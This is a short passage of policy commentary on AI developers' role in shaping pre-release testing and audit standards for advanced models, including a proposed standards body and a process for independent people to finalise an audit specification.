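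Large developers are already helping to design future oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and charges them fees. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act. In California, the working groups that advise on standards for verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies.

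Excluding developers would produce worse tests, because developers know where the useful records are and how their models fail. But they don't need the final say. Donors who want a purchase commitment to lead to a law could invite developers to comment on a draft specification, publish the comments, and have people with no financial tie to a developer decide the final text. The specification could expire after the first two rounds of audits, so that anyone who wanted to keep it would have to show that audits using it had found real problems.
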